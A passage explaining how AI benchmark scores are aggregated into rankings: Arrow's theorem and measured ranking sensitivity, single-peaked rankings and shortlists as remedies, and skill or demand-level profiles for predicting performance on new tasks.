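Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often these problems arise in real benchmarks. Zhang and Hardt measured this on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They defined *diversity* as how much the order of the models differs across a benchmark's tasks, and *sensitivity* as how far the ranking can move after a change they consider irrelevant. For averages, the change is the random answers described above, and for win rates, it is adding weaker models.

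More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest change the researchers found reversed the order of 12% of its pairs of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the largest change reversed 54% of its pairs. Diversity and this measure of sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 across benchmarks that average scores, but only 0.61 across those that use win rates, perhaps partly because the researchers had to fill in missing results.

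Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. If all tasks rank the models the same way, no weights can change the order, but if the rankings differ, some weights usually can. Whether the changes to averages are irrelevant is also debatable. Adding random answers to a task preserves the order of models on that task but makes it count for less, and a user who cares about the task would want the overall ranking to respond. High sensitivity is therefore a reason to publish each task's results separately rather than remove tasks whose rankings differ.

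Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Arrow* that Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, while real rankings have more structure. In their study, the voters are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, instead of tasks. One helpful structure is *single-peaked* rankings, where the systems can be placed on a line so that each metric ranks one system highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of metrics, majority votes then always give a consistent ranking.

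The table of A, B and C has this structure, with C in the middle. A ranks first on coding, B on dialogue and C on research, and C is never last. The rankings of X, Y and Z can't be single-peaked, because the middle system would never be last, and each of these three is last on some task.

Gordienko and colleagues tested small groups of models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Majority votes gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. Three versions of accuracy always gave a consistent ranking, but combining one version with running time and answer length did so in only 81% of cases. This fits Zhang and Hardt's trade-off, since voting works best when the metrics measure nearly the same thing. Most of the groups had only three to five models, and larger groups were less likely to have the required structure.

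When the votes form a circle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other one. If there is none, they report a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results, 40 gave a full ranking, another 21 gave a single winner, and all but one of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist. A buyer can choose from the shortlist using the criterion that matters most for the job.

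### Profiles

A tester can also publish a *profile* that gives a separate result for each ability, and let readers combine the results themselves. The scores of A, B and C are a simple profile. A profile would be more useful if it could also be used to predict how a system would do on a new task, but this requires a theory of which abilities each task needs.

Jo and Wilson describe one such theory from educational testing, the *cognitive diagnostic model*. It lists which skills a system has mastered and which skills each question requires. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. The model also includes the chance that a system with the required skills slips and the chance that one without them guesses correctly. Suppose these chances are 5% and 20%, and a system can add but not subtract. If a question requires both skills, the system's predicted chance of success is 20%.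 If the question can be solved with either skill, it is 95%. The same skills can therefore lead to very different predictions, depending on how the tester assumes the question can be solved.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025) uses *demand levels* instead of a list of mastered skills. It rates how much each task demands on several scales, such as knowledge and reasoning, and a system's profile gives the level it can handle on each. Suppose a system can handle level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in reasoning. It will probably succeed on a task that demands level 3 in knowledge and level 1 in reasoning, and probably fail if the task demands level 4 in reasoning instead. An average of the system's two levels wouldn't show that it failed because of the reasoning demand.

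Such predictions are most reliable if a system's mistakes are random once its abilities are accounted for. Jo and Wilson argue that language models violate this assumption, because changes in phrasing, settings or context shift their results systematically. A profile estimated from one phrasing of each question may therefore predict poorly when users phrase questions differently.

Profiles remove the need for one set of weights across abilities, but the comparison still depends on which abilities testers include and which tasks they use to measure each one. Adding dimensions, for example by splitting reasoning into five kinds, also makes one system less likely to dominate another.

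Testers can check the choice of dimensions more easily than the choice of weights. No experiment can show that dialogue deserves 40% of a total score, but a profile that omits an important ability will lead to wrong predictions about tasks that require it. Testers will notice those errors only if they try such tasks, so they still have to decide which tasks to try.
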